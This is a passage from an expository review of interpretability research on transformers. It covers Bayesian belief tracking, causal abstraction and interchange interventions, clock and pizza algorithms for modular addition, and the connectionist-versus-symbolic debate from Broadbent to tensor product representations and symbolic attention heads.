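*S*<sub>d</sub> is the hidden state at the current position *d*, and *z*<sub>s</sub> is the token at position *s*. Each bracket is the change in belief that one token would cause if the observer had seen only that token.

With the Mess3 numbers used above, the latest A raises the probability of its favoured state by 0.267. An A one step earlier raises it by 0.267 × 0.55, or 0.147, because the state may have changed since. After two As, the summed estimate is 0.747, close to the exact 0.735. After three, it is 0.827, while the exact belief is 0.788. Exact Bayesian updating gives a third A less weight because the first two already made it likely, but the sum counts each A as if it were the first evidence. The MLP then corrects the shape of the pattern.

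This account also predicts that the head's attention to a token should depend on how far back the token is, shrinking by a factor of 0.55 with each step. Trained heads followed this pattern almost regardless of which tokens appeared. Piotrowski and colleagues had already noticed the decay when they proposed the theory, so this match is not an independent test of it.

Processes that rarely stay in the same state for two steps in a row provide a better test. In these processes, a token immediately raises the probability of the state it favours, lowers it one step later and raises it again after two. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head can't produce this alternation. Transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the beliefs and made worse predictions. Those with two heads converged on the predicted solution, in which the heads handle alternate positions and shift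 the beliefs in opposite directions.

This account describes an algorithm as well as a representation, and it draws on both the prediction problem and the architecture. The limits of attention follow from its definition, so the researchers did not choose them to fit the results. The predicted shape fits best when tokens give a moderate amount of information about the state, and less well at the extremes. Piotrowski and colleagues also did not work out how the MLP bends the pattern, and they studied only the Mess3 family.

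### Evidence for a common cause

All these experiments tested networks on the kinds of sequence they were trained on. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) examined whether a network can apply Bayesian reasoning to a case it had not seen in training.

Their data consist of groups of three tokens in random order. One token stands for a cause, which is positive or negative, and the other two stand for its effects. Each effect has the same value as the cause with probability *p*, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context, and each context has its own tokens. Seeing one effect shifts the log-odds of the cause by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is ln 4 when *p* is 0.8. Two effects that agree shift the log-odds by twice as much, and two that disagree cancel out. With *p* = 0.8, two positive effects give odds of 16 to 1 that the cause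 is positive, the same odds as two red balls give.

The researchers trained 45 two-layer transformers with only 4,051 parameters each. In one context, they never trained the networks to predict the cause after seeing both effects. The training objective does not determine what the networks should do there, since many functions would fit the training data equally well. On these withheld cases, the error was about ten times the overall average but far below that of a random baseline.

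The networks' representations of the tokens explain this. Their initial representations arranged the tokens of every context in the same way, separating causes from effects and positive values from negative ones. Attention then combined the evidence into a belief about the cause. The final normalisation step, which rescales each token's list of numbers, converted this belief into an approximate posterior that accounted for how many tokens the network had processed. Mohammadpour and Franke also report that changing these representations altered the network's forecasts as Bayes' rule predicts. This is stronger evidence than decoding a belief, because it indicates that the network uses the representation.

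### From small networks to large ones

Experiments on these small networks show that gradient descent can produce transformers that closely approximate Bayesian inference, and in some cases show how the transformers do it. But researchers trained these networks on the same task they tested them on, with a prior that matched the test. A large language model has to infer its task from a few lines of a prompt, after training on text that was mostly about other things.

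Falck and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters, although the models they tested are now old. Dalal and colleagues also gave their tasks to frontier language models. These behaved in a broadly Bayesian way, but their uncertainty was about 55 times further from the ideal than that of the small transformer trained for the task. This figure is rough because the researchers took few samples and could see only the five most probable tokens for each forecast.

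Tests of internal representations are even harder to scale up. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Natural language would need far more hidden states than the residual stream has entries, so a large model could hold its beliefs only in compressed form. Researchers would need to know which distinctions the model had dropped, and they can't calculate the correct beliefs for comparison. Piotrowski and colleagues expect the same tension between ideal prediction and attention in large models, but have not tested this. For language models trained on ordinary text, it is best to treat Bayesian inference as a description of what pretraining favours and to measure the size of the deviations separately for each task.

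## Showing that a network runs a particular algorithm

Researchers can read belief states off a transformer's activations without knowing whether the transformer uses them. To show that a network runs a particular algorithm, they have to change its intermediate values and check that its output changes as the algorithm predicts. Causal abstraction, the theory behind this kind of test, relates a simple algorithm to a complicated system by requiring that interventions on one have the same effects as matching interventions on the other. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends it as a protection against "just-so" stories, explanations that have nothing to do with the inside of the model. Scientists have also used the theory to analyse weather patterns and human brains, where a few meaningful variables likewise summarise many small interacting ones.

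### Copying a value from one run into another

Suppose that a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It might add *a* and *b* first and then add *c*, or it might begin with *b* and *c*. The two algorithms give the same answer for every input, so nobody can tell them apart from the network's outputs alone. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out formal definitions for testing such algorithms, which amount to this procedure:

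1. Write the algorithm as a graph of named variables, each computed from earlier ones. If the network starts with *a* and *b*, then P = *a* + *b* and the output is P + *c*. The algorithm is often a symbolic program, although the definition requires only variables and rules that connect them.
2. Choose a map from activations to variables. It gives each variable its own group of activations, with no overlap, and specifies which activations stand for which values of the variable.
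3. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations in the group for P.
4. Run the network on another input, the base, but overwrite that group with the recorded activations and let the network finish its calculation.
5. Make the same change in the algorithm, by giving P its value from the source, and compare the two outputs.

This copying from one run into another is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which an algorithm predicts the result. Let the base be (1, 2, 3), which adds up to 6, and the source (4, 5, 7), which adds up to 16. The output after the swap depends on what the copied activations hold:

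| Copied activations hold | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | (4 + 5) + 3 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 1 + (5 + 7) | 13 |
| *a* + *c* | 2 + (4 + 7) | 13 |
| The whole sum | 4 + 5 + 7 | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |

An output of 12 therefore counts against the algorithm that starts with *b* and *c*, and an output of 13 counts against the one that starts with *a* and *b*. One pair of inputs is rarely enough, though. This pair cannot distinguish starting with *b* + *c* from starting with *a* + *c*, because both predict 13. With (4, 9, 7) as the source, they predict 17 and 13 respectively.

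Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output after swap } i=\text{algorithm's output after swap } i\big]$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 1 means that the algorithm predicted every result. Guessing on a yes-or-no task gives about 0.5, so a score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

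The hardest part is usually finding the right activations, because a variable may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, automates this. It uses a reversible map φ to express a layer's activations in new coordinates, swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable, reverses the map, and lets the network continue. Gradient descent adjusts φ to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. In the original method, φ is essentially a rotation.

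A network can pass this test without having performed the step in question. For example, a layer might simply hold *a*, *b* and *c* in three separate neurons. Copying the neurons for *a* and *b* gives 12, as the algorithm with P predicts, although the network has not added anything yet. Copying the neurons for *b* and *c* gives 13, so the same layer also passes the test for the rival algorithm. A researcher can check whether the addition has already happened by testing whether pairs with the same sum, such as 4 + 2 and 1 + 5, produce the same activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network implements it.

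### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face. With a modulus of 12, 5 + 7 gives 0. Researchers train small networks to take two numbers *a* and *b* and choose their sum modulo *n* from 0, 1, …, *n* − 1. They know the function exactly, so they only have to find the algorithm the network uses.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount how Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered transformers trained on modular addition. The embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the inputs, placed each input on a circle at an angle proportional to its size. The network then appeared to add the angles, an algorithm that later researchers named the "clock". With modulus *n* = 59, each step around the circle is 360/59, or about 6.1 degrees.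 The numbers 50 and 20 are at about 305 and 122 degrees, which add up to 427 degrees. This is the same direction as 67 degrees, the angle for 11, which equals 50 + 20 − 59.

With *u* and *v* as the two angles, the network can do this using the identities

$$\cos(u+v)=\cos u\cos v-\sin u\sin v,\qquad \sin(u+v)=\sin u\cos v+\cos u\sin v.$$

These require multiplying a number that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, and Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to attention. The score of each candidate answer *c* is cos(2π*f*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*), which is highest for the correct answer. The frequency *f* is the number of times the inputs wrap around the circle.

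A single frequency separates neighbouring answers poorly. At frequency 1 and *n* = 59, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. If the network adds the scores from frequency 10, the gap between the right answer and the next-highest score grows from 0.006 to 0.20. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their transformers, and tested this explanation with ablations.

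Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) then varied the attention layer. In some networks attention could learn where to draw information from, as usual. In others it was uniform, so it could only blend the two inputs in fixed proportions. The networks with uniform attention seemed to use another algorithm, the "pizza", which adds the two points on the circle as arrows:

$$(\cos u+\cos v,\;\sin u+\sin v)=2\cos\tfrac{u-v}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{u+v}{2},\;\sin\tfrac{u+v}{2}\Big)$$

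The resulting points fill a disc. The direction of each point depends on half the summed angle, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. At frequency 1, the arrows for 50 and 20 point almost opposite ways, and their sum has a length of only 0.05 out of a possible 2. At frequency 2 they nearly coincide, and the length is almost 2. A pizza network needs several frequencies partly because some pairs cancel at one frequency but not at another. It also has to treat opposite directions alike, because 5 + 6 and 40 + 30 both give 11, but at frequency 1 the first points towards 34 degrees and the second towards 214 degrees.

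This looked like Marr's distinction between carrying and counting, two procedures for one function. An interchange intervention could in principle distinguish them. In a clock, copying the intermediate value from the source (50, 20) should have the same effect as copying it from (5, 6), because both pairs give 11. In a pizza, the value copied from (50, 20) would carry almost no signal at frequency 1. Zhong and colleagues instead used two measures of the whole network. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the two embeddings, and distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's score depends on the distance between *a* and *b*. They also reported networks that contained both clocks and pizzas.

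### Are they the same algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a whole number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In a network, each frequency acts like one remainder. Neurons with that frequency fire only when the answer lies in a certain part of the frequency's circle, and combining several frequencies leaves one answer that fits them all. The theorem does not strictly apply when *n* is a prime such as 59, so they call the algorithm the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

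They also derived how many randomly chosen frequencies a network needs. By their inequality, five frequencies are enough at *n* = 59 for the right answer to score more than 0.5 above every other answer with a probability of at least 90%. The required number grows only logarithmically with *n*, as did the number they counted in trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs without attention. When they replaced neurons in MLPs with fitted sine waves, accuracy usually stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. Transformers with several layers also needed waves that depend on *a* + *b*. Replacing the neurons tests more of the calculation than swapping one variable, because the network has to work with the fitted waves in every neuron at once.

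Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and deny that the clock arises in practice. They grouped all first-layer neurons that share a frequency and studied the shape that the group's inputs form over all 3,481 pairs of numbers below 59. They proved that if each neuron receives one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*, with the two phases distributed in the same way, this shape must be a disc or a torus (the surface of a ring), so it cannot be the clock's circle. In a clock network from Zhong and colleagues' collection, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation and the points formed a disc, as in a pizza network.

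Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. They compared the resulting distributions using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Networks with trainable attention and networks with uniform attention were only about 0.03 apart. Both were 0.17 to 0.20 away from MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side, whose representations formed a torus.

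They conclude that the two kinds of transformer are very close under all metrics, which is a stronger claim than their own figures support. The distance between the two kinds on gradient symmetricity was 0.78, compared with 1.35 for the most different pair of architectures. Some neurons in the networks with trainable attention also carried an extra wave that depends on *a* + *b*, as neurons in a clock network would. The evidence therefore supports a mostly pizza-like first layer in both kinds of transformer, with a weak clock-like component in those with trainable attention.

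Whether the networks run the same algorithm depends on how coarsely we describe the steps. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all their networks compute the same map from a torus, the set of all pairs of angles, to a circle. But this map is modular addition written in angles, so any network that places numbers on circles and answers correctly must compute it. At that degree of abstraction, calling their algorithms the same means little more than that they compute the same function. The similar discs in the first layer are more informative, because a network can answer correctly without them, as the MLPs that formed a torus did. Sun and Toneva define sameness only relative to a chosen degree of abstraction, because they found that definitions without one fail.

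A similar dispute has arisen over networks that learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a list). Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that these networks treat permutations as matrices and multiply them. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied models trained in the same way and found circuits that detect cosets, which are families of related permutations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite this as a case where two apparently valid explanations of one model contradict each other, with no agreed criteria for choosing between them.

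### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests can single out one explanation. They used networks so small that a computer can list the candidate explanations. Their main network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Many formulas compute XOR through different intermediate values, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

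One common strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran each part of the network that connects inputs to output on its own, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every consistent way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found 45,543 interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

Such numbers arise because a single neuron can be read as more than one logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for the inputs (0, 0), 0.5 for (0, 1), 0.6 for (1, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). To read it as a gate, a researcher picks a threshold above which the neuron counts as "on". A threshold of 0.3 makes the neuron an OR gate, 0.8 makes it an AND gate, and 0.55 makes it a copy of the first input. If each of six hidden neurons had three readings, there would be 3⁶, or 729, combinations.

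The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, as distributed alignment search does. Méloux and colleagues tested two of the 56 XOR formulas that a network of this depth could implement if each neuron acted as a simple gate. They found 159 ways to assign the formulas' intermediate values to neurons that gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each formula.

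As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment of an algorithm to neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was not significant beyond four gates.

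Some of the disagreements in these counts matter more than others. A value that passes through several layers exists in several places, so two explanations that locate it differently may both be right. Reading a neuron as OR does conflict with reading it as AND, but XOR has only four distinct inputs (plus some added noise) for telling the two apart. A language model receives far more varied inputs, and each one could rule out some readings.

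Méloux and colleagues partly answer this objection. They trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, then examined its last layers, which have three neurons each, on the activations that real images produce. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers, so the full network must have either no valid circuit or at least that many. This extends the result about circuits, but not the one about algorithms, to realistic data. They accept that large language models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

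Researchers could respond by accepting that a network can have more than one valid explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. Explanations of a network might likewise be good enough if they allow people to predict and control it. But the comparison holds only while the explanations agree. Two algorithms that match a network on every tested input may disagree on an untested one, and then at most one of them can predict the network's output correctly.

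Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they ask whether a researcher should reject a quite different account because it uses one more node. Ayonrinde and Jaburi show that "simple" has several meanings, such as naming few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short program, and that these can rank explanations differently. They also propose that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves its balance of accuracy and complexity, and that it predicts data researchers did not have when they devised it. New data can also distinguish between two explanations of equal length.

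Méloux and colleagues also suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction. IIA tests only the activations that a researcher has assigned to variables. A fuller test would account for all the network's states and check that whatever the explanation leaves out makes no difference. Many of the 85 circuits would fail this test if the neurons they omit affect the output of the intact network.

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying that algorithm. They generate variants of each network by changing parts that don't contribute to its behaviour, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then compare the internal representations of the networks and variants. If the two networks share an algorithm, one network's representations should be no closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The resulting score, called congruity, runs from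 0 to 1.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They used 100 implementations of each of six hand-written algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On a language task in which GPT-2 and Pythia models reportedly use different circuits, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But some Pythia models scored unexpectedly high with some GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. Using the method also requires knowing beforehand which parts of the network contribute to the behaviour, so mistakes in finding the circuit affect the results.

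### Maps that can align anything

The second challenge concerns the map φ. Most researchers use rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter and colleagues proved that without a restriction on φ, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
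- every layer has activations that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The addition example shows roughly why this works. If each input produces its own pattern of activations, the pattern identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated φ can recognize (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7) from their patterns, compute the chosen algorithm's answer after the swap, and convert it into activations that make the network output that answer. It can do this equally well whether the answer is 12 or 13. The algorithm is then contained in φ itself, so the perfect score is no evidence of how the network adds.

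Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be found in practice. One network had to decide whether two equalities, *x*₁ = *x*₂ and *x*₃ = *x*₄, have the same truth value. Non-linear maps, themselves small neural networks, aligned it almost perfectly in every layer with an algorithm that computes each equality first. Linear maps aligned it well in early layers but much less well in the third, which on its own might have suggested that the network stores the two equalities early and discards them later. The most complex non-linear maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

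Their other task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. Non-linear maps nonetheless aligned the algorithm with models of all sizes. The alignment was perfect for models with random weights and somewhat worse for the small models after training. These experiments went beyond the theorem, because its proof does not cover networks that fail the task.

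In other respects, the experimental results fell short of the theorem. In the equality task, an algorithm that first copies *x*₁ and then computes the answer in one step scored around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small, since the activations seem to contain *x*₁. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher can find it from limited data, or that it will work on inputs outside that data. The IIA was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to fit the map.

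### Restrictions on the map

Each way of limiting the map gives the test some content again, but only by assuming something about how networks encode information.

| Restriction | Assumption | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable has its own neurons | Neurons are the network's natural units | Variables are often spread over many neurons, and these maps generally scored worst |
| Each variable has its own directions (linear maps) | The network encodes variables linearly | The test can miss variables that the network encodes in other ways |
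| Non-linear maps of limited complexity | The network's encoding is simpler than a map that computes the answer itself | Nobody has a principled limit on complexity |
| The map must work on new values | The network encodes new values as it does familiar ones | A true account of a network that memorised each value would fail |

Researchers can still use linear maps to test for some variables that a network encodes along a curve. In modular addition, for example, the network encodes an angle on a circle. The circle lies in a plane, so researchers can use a rotation to isolate that plane and then swap both of its coordinates together. Linear maps can fail when no linear subspace of the activation space holds the variable separately from everything else. A low score could then mean either that the network does not use the variable or that it encodes the variable in a more complicated form.

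Limiting the complexity of non-linear maps raises a problem that researchers have already debated for probes. A sufficiently powerful probe can learn to compute a property by itself, and researchers tried to correct for this by measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, or how long a description it needs. Sutter and colleagues observe that researchers never agreed on a solution, and expect the same difficulty with non-linear maps.

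They recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear. Their results give some support to this. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a linear map's IIA rose over training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while a complex map scored nearly perfectly from the start. But they say they cannot turn this into a formal argument for linear encoding. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score can come from the map alone, and this check works for any kind of map.

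## Symbolic algorithms and the networks that approximate them

A symbolic algorithm applies rules to discrete symbols based on their position in a structure, regardless of which symbols they are. Carrying in decimal addition is an example, because the same rule applies to every column and every pair of digits. A network's behaviour often fits such an algorithm closely but not perfectly, and this has two possible explanations. The network may carry out the symbolic algorithm unreliably, as a worn cash register still adds by carrying even though one of its wheels sometimes slips. Or it may follow a different procedure, which the symbolic algorithm describes only roughly. In the first case, the network's weights and activations matter only at the implementational level, but in the second, an accurate algorithmic account has to include them.

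Causal abstraction can measure how well an algorithm fits a network. Psychologists had no such measurements in the 1980s, but they were already arguing about how to interpret an imperfect fit.

### The exchange with Broadbent

In 1985 James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a model of memory in which no unit stands for any particular thing. Each memory is a pattern of activation over many units, and learning slightly changes the connections between them, so different memories share the same connections. In standard theories, memories were separate. In John Morton's logogen model, for example, each word has its own detector, called a logogen.

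Donald Broadbent accepted that memories are probably distributed in this way but thought psychologists could ignore this. According to Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, he argued that distribution matters only at the implementational level, while psychology belongs at the computational level. In their account, he left out the algorithmic level, and their reply depends on that omission. McClamrock, however, describes him as placing the standard theories at the algorithmic level.

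Broadbent pointed out that a system with separate stores can compute anything that a distributed one can. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that this makes the two equivalent only at the computational level. Two ways of sorting a list also give the same result, but the time one takes may grow exponentially with the length of the list, while the time the other takes grows only a little faster than the length. Psychologists measure speed, difficulty and errors under noise, all of which depend on the algorithm. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that their model and Morton's were rival theories at the algorithmic level.

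Some colleagues of Rumelhart and McClelland compared the logogen model to a program in Pascal, a human-readable language, and the distributed model to the assembly code compiled from it. On this view, the distributed model adds only detail. Rumelhart and McClelland thought the comparison misleading, because assembly code is sure to match a Pascal program exactly only if it was compiled from that program. Most possible assembly programs are not compiled from a higher-level program, and neither are trained networks.

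Rumelhart and McClelland preferred a comparison with physics, which they credited to Paul Smolensky. Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory make the same predictions for most objects, and Newtonian mechanics is easier to use, but in some situations only quantum theory is right. Logogens might likewise be convenient approximations. Experiments on repeated words had led theorists to give a word several logogens, such as one for print and one for speech. Rumelhart and McClelland asked whether a word has one logogen, three, or perhaps two and a half. The question does not arise in their own model, because something like a logogen emerges from the connections and can be partly shared.

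Physicists know in advance where Newtonian mechanics will fail, but Rumelhart and McClelland did not identify a similar limit for logogens.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn posed a dilemma for anyone who models the mind with neural networks. Their argument rests on systematicity, the fact that abilities come in related groups. For example, anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A classical system, which manipulates symbols by rules, has this property automatically because it builds both sentences from the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network without such structure cannot explain systematicity, while a network with it merely implements a classical system, which psychologists can study without considering the network.

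Smolensky argued in *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that symbolic rules approximately describe a process whose exact laws apply to the activations of individual units. On this view, a network can have systematic structure without implementing any classical system exactly. Training also sets no targets for the hidden units between input and output, so their activity need not match a theorist's symbols.

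An earlier model of English verbs shows how a network can seem to follow a rule. Children aged three to five often say "taked" and "goed", and psychologists had taken these errors as evidence that the children had discovered the rule of adding "-ed". *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence* (McClelland, 1988) describes a network that McClelland and Rumelhart trained to turn the sounds of a verb into those of its past tense. It had a single layer of adjustable connections, with no rules and no entries for individual words. Regular verbs all change the connections in compatible ways, so at some stages of learning the network applies the regular pattern to irregular verbs as well. McClelland accepted that critics had found real shortcomings and that the model was not correct as it stood, but it still showed that errors like "goed" don't prove that a child has learned a rule.

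Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that network models are theories of implementation, but denied that this makes them irrelevant to psychology. One can specify a program without mentioning the machine that runs it, yet the machine still affects how fast the program runs and what happens when parts break.

Their clearest example concerns speed. Neurons are slow, and some researchers estimated that a mental process lasting less than a second can have at most about 100 sequential steps. One way to add two numbers is to move 1 at a time from the second to the first until the second reaches zero. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in under a second, but this method would need a million steps, so people cannot be using it. Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that nobody knows whether the firing of a neuron is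 the right unit for counting steps. Chater and Oaksford replied that the limit would still exclude many algorithms if it were ten or a hundred times higher, and even 10,000 steps are far too few for this method of addition.

The medium can also explain the kind of mistake a damaged system makes. If similar things have similar patterns of activation, damage to the pattern for one fruit may produce the name of another, such as "apricot". A symbolic system that stores each word as an arbitrary code would not be expected to fail in this way. Chater and Oaksford add that a psychology confined to rules for manipulating symbols would exclude many established subjects, including Marr's own models of early vision.

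None of this refutes the claim that the mind runs a symbolic algorithm. A classical theorist can accept all the constraints from the medium and look for a symbolic algorithm that meets them, although Chater and Oaksford doubted that anyone would find one.

### Tensor products

Smolensky also proposed, in 1990, a way for lists of numbers to hold symbolic structures. Suppose a network represents "cats" by (1, 2) and "dogs" by (3, 1). If it represents a sentence by adding up the lists for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same representation, because the two nouns contribute (4, 3) in either order. A tensor product representation avoids this by giving each position, or role, its own list of numbers. It multiplies every number for a word by every number for the word's role, and adds up the resulting grids.

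Let the role of subject be (1, 1) and that of object be (1, −1). The nouns in the two sentences then give different grids:

$$\text{cats chase dogs:}\;\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{dogs chase cats:}\;\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

A simple calculation recovers the subject, which is not apparent from the numbers. Multiplying the first grid by (1, 1) and halving the result gives (1, 2), which is "cats". Multiplying the same grid by (1, −1) and halving gives (3, 1), which is "dogs".

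*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) looked for this structure in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Tensor products closely approximated the representations of networks trained on artificial data to reproduce sequences. But for four models trained on natural sentences, a bag of words, which records the words but not their order, was almost as good an approximation as more structured representations. The sentence models therefore came close to the kind of network that Fodor and Pylyshyn had warned about.

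McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, extended the method to other kinds of network. For one of their recurrent networks, which reverses a list of letters, it works as follows:

1. One half of the network, the encoder, reads a list such as Q M Z and compresses it into a single list of numbers, **E**. The other half, the decoder, produces Z M Q from **E**.
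2. The researchers propose symbols (the letters) and roles for them.
3. They fit the lists **f**ᵢ for symbols and **r**ᵢ for roles, and a final adjustment *W* and **b**, so that the tensor product formula comes as close as possible to **E**:

$$\mathbf{E}\;\approx\;W\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i\otimes \mathbf{r}_i\Big)+\mathbf{b}$$

4. They give the decoder the formula's result instead of **E** and check whether it still reverses the list.

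The substitution left the networks' behaviour largely unchanged, and the researchers report similar structure in seven language models with billions of parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20b. They also edited a network's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" modified the object instead of the subject, and the network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

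A network could in principle keep a separate code for every pairing of word and role, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. To test this, the researchers fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which it was. The networks must therefore combine words with roles in a regular way, as systematicity requires.

This is good evidence about representation, but an algorithm also has steps, and the formula does not describe the steps by which a network uses the structure. A close approximation also cannot be used to decide between Smolensky and his opponents, because he predicted one, and a classical theorist who thinks the network implements symbols with a little noise would too.

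### Attention heads that handle variables

Another experiment offers evidence about the steps. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on short puzzles built from randomly chosen words, so memorised associations between the words could not help. In an ABA puzzle, two complete examples such as "lamp, river, lamp" and "stone, cloud, stone" come before an unfinished one, "piano, apple", and the right answer is "piano". In an ABB puzzle, the third word repeats the second, so the answer would be "apple". The model was right 95% of the time.

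Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads that together solve the puzzle:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the last word of each example with the words before it. They record which position it matches, and so whether it plays the part of A or B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the completed examples to predict which variable comes next, here A.
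- Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the word that fills this variable in the unfinished example and raise its score.

Symbolic induction heads are mostly different heads from ordinary induction heads. A head's symbolic induction score was almost unrelated to its score on the standard test for induction heads (a correlation of 0.13). Its correlation with the head's function-vector score was 0.82, so function-vector heads, which Yin and Steinhardt found most important for accuracy in larger models, may be doing something like symbolic induction.

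The main test copies activations between prompts that have the same last word in each example. One prompt might contain "lamp, river, lamp" and end with "piano, apple", while the other contains "river, lamp, lamp" and ends with "apple, piano". The correct answer to both is "piano". If a head's output encodes the rule, copying it from the second prompt into the first should push the model towards "apple". That is the right answer to neither prompt, so copying a word from the other prompt's answer could not have this effect. The shift occurred in the layers and positions that the explanation predicted.

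The researchers also removed heads, starting with those that had the strongest effect, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the weakest heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads to reduce the probability as much.

These heads perform recognisably symbolic operations, including looking up the value of a variable. But the outputs of the first two groups retained some information about the particular words, so the variables are not fully abstract. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model approximates the three-step procedure, and suggest that the leftover information might explain why content affects models' reasoning. The copying and removal tests used about 20 prompts each, and the study covered one model and two very simple rules. The copying score measures how far the scores of the two words move, not how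 often the answer changes.

### Symbols at the computational level

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, propose to settle the debate between symbolic and neural network accounts by assigning them to different levels. They use symbolic systems such as grammar and logic to describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve (Marr's computational level), and neural networks to describe how minds approximate the solutions (the algorithmic level). A formalism can be used at more than one level. Logic, for example, can define which conclusions are valid, or it can be a hypothesis about the steps people take to reach them. Griffiths and colleagues recommend it mainly for the first purpose.

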